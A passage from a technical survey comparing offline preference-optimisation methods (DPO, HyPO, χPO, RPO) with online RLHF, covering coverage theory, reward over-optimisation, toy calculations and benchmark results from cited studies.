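$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = e \times \frac{0.30}{0.50} \approx 1.63.$$

The optimum $\pi^*$ has this ratio, with probabilities of 0.238 for B and 0.146 for A. A policy with probabilities of 0.0163 for B and 0.01 for A has the same ratio, and can spread the remaining 0.97 over other responses in any way. Suppose it all goes to E, a line of gibberish that has a reward of 0 and that the reference model writes one time in a million. The DPO loss is the same for both policies, but the KL-penalised objective is 1.23 for $\pi^*$ and about −13.3 for the gibberish policy.

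The KL penalty in the objective that DPO comes from doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, and DPO never generates any. The other responses do affect $Z(x)$, but it cancels out of DPO's loss. The true $Z$ of 3.43 gives A a log-ratio of −1.23. The gibberish policy gives A a log-ratio of −3.91, which implies a $Z$ of 50. That would be correct if E had a reward of 17.7 and C and D had extremely low ones. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because it affects only the gap between the log-ratios of A and B, not their level.

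In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) describe the problem as having too few equations, because each pair constrains one difference between two unknowns and there are far more possible responses than pairs. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. Training with DPO, IPO or SLiC moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

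This freedom can also be useful. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) considers three equally likely responses with the features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$. Suppose the second beats the first by a margin of 1, and the third is not in the log. A model with one weight per feature that fits this margin also scores the third 1 above the second, so the probabilities become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both logged responses have become less likely, which is right if the true reward follows the features. If it does not, the same generalisation produces the harmful likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found with refusals.

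### Why online training needs less coverage

Song and colleagues prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee good performance, whereas online RLHF needs only local coverage. They assume that both kinds of method estimate rewards accurately on average over responses from the reference model. DPO's estimate is the reward implied by the policy's log-ratios.

Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, and the reference model produces only the first two. If the policy slightly underestimates the rewards of those two, their probabilities sum to less than one and the third response gets the rest. The reference model never produces the third response, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is minus infinity, however small the estimation error.

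Online RLHF avoids this because its reward model is a separate network, and trainers routinely clip or normalise the scores. Suppose every score lies between $-R$ and $R$. The trained policy must do at least as well on its own objective as the reference model, which has no KL penalty, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\hat r] \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

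With scores between −3 and 3 and $\beta = 1$, the KL divergence is at most 6, which rules out the gibberish policy (13.3). The reward implied by a DPO policy is not limited to a fixed range.

For both DPO and online RLHF, the shortfall from the optimum is at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the mean squared reward error. For DPO, $C$ is the global coverage constant. For online RLHF, $C$ is the coverage constant for policies with a KL divergence of up to $2R/\beta$.

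The theorem shows that a terrible policy can fit the data, but it doesn't show that DPO training will find it. The infinite penalty also requires a response with zero probability under the reference model, and ordinary language models give every response some probability. Local coverage is not always much easier to achieve than global coverage. A policy with a KL divergence of 6 could still write E about 48% of the time, or 480,000 times as often as the reference model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the local constant can grow exponentially, but assume that it is reasonably small.

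Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds the missing penalty to DPO. At each step the current policy generates some new responses, and the trainer uses them to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. Estimating it doesn't require scoring the responses, so HyPO needs no reward model or value function. HyPO is not strictly offline because it generates text during training.

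Song and colleagues tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL divergence is clear for both models. The smaller model's gain in win rate is less certain, because results varied by about 2.5 points between runs. PPO achieved higher win rates in an earlier study with a similar setup.

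They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Researchers first measured over-optimisation carefully in methods that use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, trained a second reward model on its labels, and optimised against the second. The gold score rose at first and then fell.

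DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found that the win rate also rose, peaked and then fell as the KL divergence increased. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each. They measured the win rate by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

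With a weak KL constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the first pass through the data. The model had not trained on any pair twice by then, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. Models trained with IPO deteriorated less than those trained with the other two losses, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation.

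A formula from Gao and colleagues' work fits these curves well. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times its value at the peak. A quadratic in $d$ fits about equally well, so the data support a rise and then a fall more strongly than they support this particular formula.

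Stopping at the peak is difficult because the usual training metrics do not show when it occurs. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy in ranking preference pairs predicted the win rate. A developer who trains offline therefore still has to generate responses from several checkpoints and have them judged.

Preference data often favor longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this, but length is only part of the problem, because correcting for it did not remove the hump. Smaller models relied on length more, as did models kept closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, learns the simplest feature that separates good responses from bad ones.

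### Pessimistic rewards

Conservative Q-learning applies pessimism to action values, and *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends it to reward models. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and finds all the weights that are plausible given the comparisons. It then scores each policy by the lowest value that any of these weights allows. If the reward of C is 2 ± 0.3 and that of D is 3 ± 2.5, C counts as 1.7 and D as 0.5, so the method chooses C.

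Comparisons provide information only about differences between rewards, so Zhu and colleagues measure every policy against a common reference point, ideally a type of response that appears often in the log. Without one, the reward of even a response with plenty of data can seem infinitely uncertain.

They construct a problem with four responses in which a policy chosen by the best estimate of the reward falls at least 0.1 short of the optimum on average, no matter how many comparisons are collected. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons. Their experiments used simulated data, and they say the method may not be possible to implement directly when the reward model is a neural network. They regard the usual KL penalty as a practical substitute.

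### A stronger penalty than KL

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitute is too weak. A policy with a KL divergence of only 1 can write the one-in-a-million response E nearly 10% of the time. Its average ratio $C^{\pi}$ is about 9,000, a much better indication of how unreliable its reward estimate might be. This average differs from the chi-squared divergence only by a constant and a scaling factor, so the paper uses that divergence as the penalty.

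Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the logarithm of $z = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, χPO uses

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

The new term $z$ comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm stays because the chi-squared penalty alone can push a probability to exactly zero, and the policy would then no longer determine the reward. χPO also clips the margin between the two responses. If true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to roughly $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ under the KL penalty. For $R = 3$ and $\beta = 0.3$, these factors are about 11 and 22,000.

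An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect. The reference model gives a safe answer, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time. One is brilliant, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, as are the remaining 49% of answers. A log of 100 pairs has about a 13% chance of containing neither rare answer, in which case the data cannot show which one is brilliant. Suppose both methods guess wrong. I calculated the resulting policies for three values of $\beta$.

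| $\beta$ | DPO: safe answer | DPO: wrong rare answer | DPO: mean reward | χPO: safe answer | χPO: wrong rare answer | χPO: mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.00 | 95% | 5% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 | 78% | 2% | 0.39 |

No offline method could find the brilliant answer here except by luck. But the data show that the safe answer is better than the common worthless ones, and always giving it would earn 0.5. χPO comes close to this at low $\beta$, while DPO earns at most about 0.42 at any $\beta$. DPO is slightly ahead at $\beta = 0.2$, so χPO's advantage depends on $\beta$, and the best $\beta$ depends on quantities the developer does not know. Huang and colleagues tested χPO on language models only for the TL;DR summarisation task, so there is less evidence for its use in general chat.

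### Adding imitation to DPO

A simpler defence adds an ordinary likelihood loss to DPO. In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive this method from pessimism and call it regularised preference optimisation (RPO). They look for the policy that does best when the reward function is chosen to make the policy's reward as low as possible while still fitting the comparisons. Under mild conditions, this problem reduces to minimising the DPO loss plus a loss for imitating some baseline, such as the preferred responses in the log.

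In the example with only A and B in the log, imitating B adds 4.12 to the loss of the gibberish policy. It adds only 0.48 for a policy that splits all its probability between A and B in the same ratio of 1.63, so the gibberish policy no longer fits equally well. But imitation also pushes the probabilities of C and D, the two best responses, towards zero.

Liu and colleagues prove that their pessimistic method works as long as the log covers one good policy. Huang and colleagues object that the guarantee for DPO with imitation requires a convex set of policies, roughly one in which any mixture of two policies is also available. Neural networks do not meet this condition. In the example with two rare answers, only two policies are available, one favoring the brilliant answer and one favoring the worthless answer. The reference model writes both answers equally often, so imitating it does not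 favor either policy. The example disproves the general guarantee, but it does not show that imitation fails in practice, because a real network can represent far more than two policies.

The practical evidence is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues report that RPO beat DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 when they followed the training set-ups of two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr chat models. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, adding a likelihood term also stopped the fall in refusals. Of the defences discussed here, RPO and HyPO have both improved chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Only RPO does so without generating new text.

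### Two chances to be right

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, address errors in the models that alignment relies on. To estimate how often a new policy's responses would beat the reference policy's, they combine two methods. One predicts the winner with a model of human preferences. The other uses the actual labels and reweights the logged responses by $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The combined estimate is the prediction plus the preference model's reweighted errors on the logged pairs.

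Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and people prefer B to A 73% of the time. A policy that always writes B then beats the reference policy 61.5% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If the preference model wrongly gives B a 60% chance against A, the predicted win rate is 55%. The model is off by 13 points on the half of logged pairs that contrast A with B, so the correction adds 6.5 points and gives the right answer. If the preference model is right but the estimate of the reference policy is wrong, the model's errors average zero, so the correction also averages zero, even with the wrong weights. With enough data, the final estimate is therefore correct if either the preference model or the estimate of the reference policy is correct.

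This protection is useful when another company's chatbot wrote the log and its probabilities are unknown. It also works when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, if the reference policy is right. However, it cannot replace coverage, because a response that the behaviour policy never writes has no logged errors to correct, and the theory requires $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to be finite. Xu and colleagues also sample from the policy while training it with this estimate, so their method generates new text, as HyPO does.

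### The best that a fixed log allows

When the log covers a good policy but not every policy, an offline method can still learn to do about as well as the good one. With a suitable $\beta$, Huang and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall from any policy $\pi'$ is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi'}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent, $n$ the number of preference pairs and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. Halving the bound takes four times as much data. For the toy prompt, matching a policy that always answers D would take about 7.6 times as many pairs as matching $\pi^*$, because their average ratios are 20 and 2.64. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so it says more about how the error scales than about how many pairs a developer needs.

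A better algorithm could not improve this rate much in general. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove that every method has a shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ on some problem, which matches the shortfall of their pessimistic method up to a constant. The log must cover more policies if no single reward explains people's preferences, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that covering one good policy is then not enough for any offline method.

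Even perfect training has a limit, whether online or offline. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective raises the mean reward by exactly

$$\beta\,\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*\big)\Big].$$

For the toy prompt, this gain is 0.53 + 0.48 = 1.01, which is the optimum's mean reward of 1.76 minus the reference model's 0.75. They also show how to estimate the gain before training, using only scored samples from the reference model. But the earlier log of five A, three B and two C contains no D, so it would give an estimate of 0.65, and a developer with only this log would underestimate how much alignment could achieve.

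Errors in the reward model reduce the real gain further. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the possible loss grows with the size of the errors and with $1/\beta$, so the same error can cause a larger loss when optimisation is stronger. Under mild assumptions, averaging the scores of several reward models reduces this loss. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, but models trained on the same log may all be wrong about responses missing from it.

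## How large is the gap between offline and online training, and what causes it?

Online RLHF can train its reward model on the same preference pairs that an offline method uses directly. Even then, online training usually produces a better policy, which is surprising because it uses no extra human judgements.

### Why new responses should not help

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains the puzzle with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. A reward model is derived from the preference pairs, so it may lose some of what the annotators revealed, but it cannot add to it. The new responses come from the policy and contain no human judgement. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes this kind of online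 training as a form of offline reinforcement learning that uses a learned reward model.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the two methods have the same optimum regardless of how many pairs there are or what they cover. DPO finds the policy whose implied reward, $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference model, best fits the pairs. A separate reward model that can represent exactly the same rewards minimises the same loss on the same pairs, so it learns the same reward, $\hat r$. The policy that maximises $\hat r$ minus the KL penalty has $\hat r$ as its implied reward, up to a constant for each prompt, so it is the same policy that DPO finds. The proof also assumes that both methods reach their exact optimum and that the network can represent the resulting policy. If a gap appears in practice, at least one of these assumptions must be wrong.

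### DPO against PPO in 2024

In early 2024, DPO held many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, suspected that researchers were running PPO badly. They normalised the advantages, used large batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. With these changes, PPO beat DPO on every dialogue and coding task they tried. On the competitive programming benchmark CodeContest, their 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4% of problems with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts, compared with 16.4% for the 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode.

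They blamed DPO's weakness on responses missing from the training data. In a test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one missing response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated missing responses, but PPO generates such responses during training, so its KL penalty limited the effect of this error. Song and colleagues analysed this coverage problem in the same year.

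PPO and DPO differ in their losses as well as in the source of their responses, and most of the tuning here went into PPO. In coding, tests can also give every new program a true score, which is information that a fixed log doesn't contain. The results show that a well-tuned PPO pipeline could beat DPO, but they don't show that new responses were the reason.

### One loss, two sources of responses

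*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, removed most of these differences. It used four public datasets: one of summaries, one of comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website, and two from Anthropic on helpfulness and harmlessness. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled all the pairs, standing in for true human preferences.

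Offline training used the relabelled pairs directly. Online training first used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new responses from the current policy. The preference model and the policy each had 770 million parameters. Both methods used the IPO loss, so they differed only in the pairs that went into it.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to over-optimise. They measured each policy's win rate against a strong fixed policy that had trained online with the large preference model itself. At the same KL divergence, online training generally won more often, and its best policy beat the best offline one on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Tuning cannot explain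 the gap, since they tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training.

### Five explanations

Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because it sees a wider range of responses. They saved every pair from an online run, together with its label, and trained a new copy of the starting model on them. Training in the original order repeats the online run. Training in random order did little better than training on the ordinary log, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. So on most of the datasets, the order of the pairs mattered, but it did not have to be exact. Performance held steady with light shuffling and dropped only with more thorough shuffling.

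Tang and colleagues also tested whether the gap arises because the logged responses are too poor. They used the finished online policy to generate both responses in every pair and the large preference model to label them. Offline training on these much better responses produced a model barely better than the starting model and far worse than the online policy.

The toy prompt shows how this can happen. Suppose a log compares only the two best responses, C and D. With $\beta = 1$, DPO moves probability from C to D, but the log contains no comparison that would lower the probability of A, the worst response, which the reference model writes half the time. If the other probabilities stay fixed, the mean reward rises only from 0.75 to 0.80. A log that compares A with C raises it to 1.35, even though its responses are worse on average, because training on it lowers the probability of a bad response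 that the model often writes.

Further experiments by Tang and colleagues support this reading. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or something close to it. A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

Their third explanation was that the separate preference model might judge responses better than the policy. It did, classifying 70–90% of its training pairs correctly, while offline policies, used as classifiers, peaked at about 70%. But a policy's accuracy as a classifier was a poor guide to the quality of its responses. Online policies classified slightly under half of the logged pairs correctly and still wrote better responses than the offline policies. Offline training made the preferred responses less likely and the rejected ones even less likely, so the policy could rank responses well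 without tending to write the preferred ones. Razin and colleagues studied this drop in the likelihood of preferred responses, which is called likelihood displacement.

To test whether the pairwise loss causes the gap, Tang and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary likelihood loss on the better response of each pair, which is a simple kind of filtering. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but on Chatbot Arena offline filtering did as well or slightly better. With this loss, training on the shuffled data from an online run worked about as well as online training. For filtering, most of the benefit of online training seems to come from a wider range of responses, whereas pairwise losses also need the responses to be recent.

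Finally, they tried larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between offline and online training shrank slowly, and they could not tell whether it would close.

### The gap on a more recent model

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta later measured the gap on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For math, a program marked each solution right or wrong. For chat, they used 1,000 prompts written by real users and paired the best and worst of several responses, as ranked by an existing reward model. The AlpacaEval column gives length-adjusted win rates judged by GPT-4, and the other three columns give math accuracy.

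| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | – | – | – | 78.7 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 |

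Offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's gain on each of these benchmarks. On AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge, the score rose from 32.0 before training to 39.4 with offline DPO and 62.8 with online DPO, so offline DPO achieved only 24% of the online gain. The published table lists these three scores under Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, but two of its column headings appear to be swapped, because a second table gives 32.0 and 62.8 as AlpacaEval scores.

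The chat scores probably overstate how much the model improved. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online model beat the untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama on AlpacaEval, 62.8 to 43.5, but lost to it on Arena-Hard, 50.4 to 56.4. Online training on chat also lowered the model's Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math together avoided that drop, and the resulting model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

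The starting model wrote the offline responses, so the comparison measures staleness, meaning the effect of changes in the policy since it wrote them. It does not measure the effect of training on old human text or text from another company's chatbot, where Tang and colleagues' experiments suggest that offline training would do worse.

In other ways, the comparison favours online training. The program and the reward model gave true or independent scores to responses outside the log, so the online runs received new information, whereas the reward model in the original puzzle has learned only from the logged pairs. The policies also had different KL divergences, and some runs updated the reference model along with the policy, which allows the policy to move further from where it started.

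### How often to refresh the responses

In mathematics, semi-online training with a refresh every 100 steps worked as well as fully online training. In chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 steps too unstable with their settings, but intervals of 5 and 10 came close to fully online training. The small chat dataset may be part of the reason, because 32 steps covered all its prompts. These results agree with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling did no harm.

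Between refreshes, the copy of the policy that writes the responses can produce many in parallel without waiting for the next update. Lanchantin and colleagues expect this to be particularly attractive for large models, where generating text takes more compute. They also consider semi-online training viable for agents, because the policy can keep updating while long tasks are still running.

The toy prompt shows why an occasional refresh may be enough. Ten responses from the reference model have a 40% chance of including D, the best one. Once training has moved the policy halfway to the optimum $\pi^*$, the probability of D rises from 0.05 to 0.17, and ten responses from the updated policy have an 85% chance of including it. Each refresh gives the reward model better responses to choose from, and a few more training steps between refreshes change those responses only a little.

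Refreshing the responses may also reduce likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added a likelihood loss for the preferred response, which had helped in offline experiments, but saw no benefit. They explain that the preferred responses had not become much less likely without it. In mathematics, however, they needed to update the reference model, because when they kept it fixed, responses could become very short and the reward fell.

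### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues studied why online training helps even when the reward model learns from the same pairs as offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the win rates against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o.

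| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2% | – |
| DPO on new pairs from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline DPO, then DPO on new pairs from the result | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Offline DPO achieved about 80% of the gain from one round of new pairs, a much larger share than in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. The two studies differ in many ways, but the gap would plausibly be smaller when new responses bring no new information.

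They also use the word "online" differently. In the fourth row, the fine-tuned model wrote all its summaries before training began, so Lanchantin and colleagues would call this run offline.

| Study | Offline responses | Online responses | Judge of the new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Existing pairs, which the starting model had learned to imitate | From the current policy at each step | Preference model trained on the same pairs |
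| Swamy and colleagues | Existing pairs from a variety of policies | One batch from the starting model or from the offline DPO model | Reward model trained on the same pairs |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | From the starting model | From the current policy at each step | A program or an independent reward model |

The 6-point gain in the fourth row therefore can't come from sampling an updated policy. It may come from a better match between the log and the starting model. When Swamy and colleagues built the original log from the fine-tuned model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, a round of training on new pairs from that model did about as well as offline DPO. A further round on pairs from the DPO-trained model, which is an updated policy, still helped.

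Swamy and colleagues considered several other explanations for the gap. Online training might optimise better because it has more data, but nearly tripling the data with new prompts barely changed the win rate. It might control the KL divergence better, as the coverage theorems suggest, but a gap remained even though all their runs used the same kind of KL control. They also note that adding the missing KL penalty to DPO, as Song and colleagues did, has not entirely closed the gap.

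They did find that the separate reward model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than the reward implied by the DPO policy, and that it was better at picking the best of several new summaries. Both models had the same size, starting point and data, so something else must explain the difference.

Their answer is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. In a maze, they note, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find a route, a policy has to know which way to turn in every cell. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, the reward model will learn the rule for judging before the policy learns the rule for acting. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best under some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs by accident.

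This would break the equivalence proof without contradicting the data-processing inequality, because the reward model adds a bias toward simple rewards, not new information. That bias helps if people's real preferences are simple.

Some of the evidence supports this explanation. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among a 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries about as well as a reward model of the policy's size, so judging summaries doesn't seem to need a large network. The later version of the paper also tests two tasks on which judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the summary is two words long, so there is little to plan. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round with new pairs raised this only to 23.2%. In the other, the score is ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. A model that knew the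 reference well enough to judge a summary this way could just write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, compared with 0.352 after another round with new pairs and 0.358 after a second pass through the old pairs instead.

Neither test is conclusive. A reward model cannot learn much about reference summaries that are missing from its training data, and a poor reward model would make new pairs useless under any explanation of the gap. Two-word summaries are also easier for a fixed dataset to cover, so better coverage could explain that result just as well.

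Tang and colleagues' shuffled data are harder to explain this way. The shuffled pairs included all the responses from an online run, already labelled by the separate preference model. If online training did better only because judging responses is simpler than writing them, offline training on these pairs should have done as well, but with a pairwise loss it mostly did not. The difference between judging and writing may explain why the reward model is accurate, but how well the policy learns from it still seems to depend on recent responses.

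### When the reward model is the weaker part

A reward model may be inaccurate. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study cases where the reward model or the policy is too limited to represent its target, even with unlimited data. They measure the result using the usual KL-penalised objective with the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
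|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent $\pi^*$ | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot represent $\pi^*$ | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When the policy has limited capacity but the reward model does not, RLHF finds the best policy available, because it learns the true reward and then maximises the true objective. DPO fits the policy to comparisons between responses that the reference model tends to write, and the policy that fits these comparisons best may not score best on that objective. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in online DPO too, so collecting new responses is not always enough to close the gap.

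The top-right cell is the clearest theoretical case for offline training. With a large policy and a small or badly trained reward model, the reward model loses information that the policy could have used. Shi and colleagues think this explains why DPO beat PPO in one of Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, where the reward model started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes. Their own tests, with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, agree with the theory. DPO did better when they froze most of the reward model's layers, and RLHF did better when they instead froze half of the policy's layers. But these tests used online DPO, so they are stronger evidence for learning without a reward model than for learning from a fixed log.

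If both models are limited but can represent the same set of rewards, RLHF and offline DPO are equally good, as in Swamy and colleagues' theorem. Online DPO can then outperform both if it receives true preferences for its new responses.

Shi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why learning to judge responses may take less data than learning to write them. A reward model needs to learn only the reward of the full response. A policy that writes token by token also needs to learn the soft value of every partial response, which depends on how the reference model would finish it. In the toy case, A and D both begin with "Yes". A reward model needs to learn that their rewards are 0 and 3, but the policy also has to learn that "Yes" has a soft value of 1.01, which would change if the reference model wrote D more often.

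They prove this for a task with two tokens. A response has $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the reward of the first token, and the log contains $n$ pairs. The squared error in the estimated rewards is then of order

$$\frac{k \log d}{n} \;\text{ for the reward model}, \qquad \frac{d}{n} \;\text{ for DPO}.$$

The reward model can exclude the irrelevant features, but DPO cannot because the soft value combines the simple reward with the reference model's behavior. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that good reward models can rely on only 4–8% of their features. If 5% of 4,096 features were relevant, the reward model's error would be about 2.4 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants.

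The result for the reward model requires searching for the fit with the fewest relevant features, which is impractical when there are many features. Shi and colleagues also analyse a faster method, but its proven error bound falls only as $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. DPO's lower bound of $d/n$ applies once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more, where it is smaller than the faster method's bound, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for the faster method. Their experiments give more direct evidence. On two kinds of preference, with between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs, an ordinary reward model learned better than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

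### Finding responses that were unlikely at first

Tajwar and colleagues focus more on how training shifts probability among responses than on the judge. They separate on-policy sampling, which means training on new responses from the current policy, from the negative gradient, an update that directly lowers the probability of a bad response. Earlier comparisons had mixed the two.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
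|---|---|---|
| PPO, REINFORCE | Yes | Yes |
| Offline DPO, IPO | No | Yes |
| Filtering or weighting, repeated on new responses | Yes | No |
| Filtering or weighting on a fixed log | No | No |

In both small constructed problems and full language models, they found that methods with either feature generally beat methods with neither, and that combining the two worked better still. Plain likelihood training moves probability slowly because it tries to raise the probability of every good response in the data. The other methods can quickly concentrate probability on a few of the best responses.

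How much this matters depends on how often the reference model already writes the best responses. If it writes them often, offline likelihood training can be good enough. If they are rare, as D is in the toy case, the policy has to move far from the reference model, and both features help. The gap therefore depends on the task and the starting model as much as on the algorithm. This could explain why Tang and colleagues found that filtering on a fixed log was enough for Chatbot Arena but not for the other datasets, though they did not check how likely the best responses were under the starting model.

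The importance of recent responses is also consistent with Tajwar and colleagues' account. A negative gradient is most useful on a mistake the policy still makes. As training on a fixed log continues, more of the updates target mistakes the policy has stopped making, and these are the updates that cause harm in off-policy REINFORCE. New responses keep the updates focused on current mistakes, even if the reward model that scores them is unchanged.

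### Beyond pairwise losses

Nearly all of these comparisons use pairwise losses such as DPO and IPO, so they may exaggerate the gap for other offline methods. Tang and colleagues' results suggest this, since shuffling the data hurt filtering less. In Luo and colleagues' feedback experiments, filtering a fixed log did about as well as GRPO on general reasoning but much worse on mathematics.

Their return-conditioned model followed the same pattern when trained only offline. Hu and colleagues' score-conditioned model tied with PPO, but that comparison used chat responses rather than mathematics.

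Training a return-conditioned model on a log uses neither on-policy sampling nor a negative gradient, so by Tajwar and colleagues' account, the model should do well where good responses are already common. A fine-tuned chat model probably produces friendly, detailed answers often, but correct solutions to hard mathematics problems are often much rarer. Both studies' results are consistent with that prediction, but neither study varied how common good responses were while keeping the task the same.

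## Is training on fixed data cheaper, steadier or safer?

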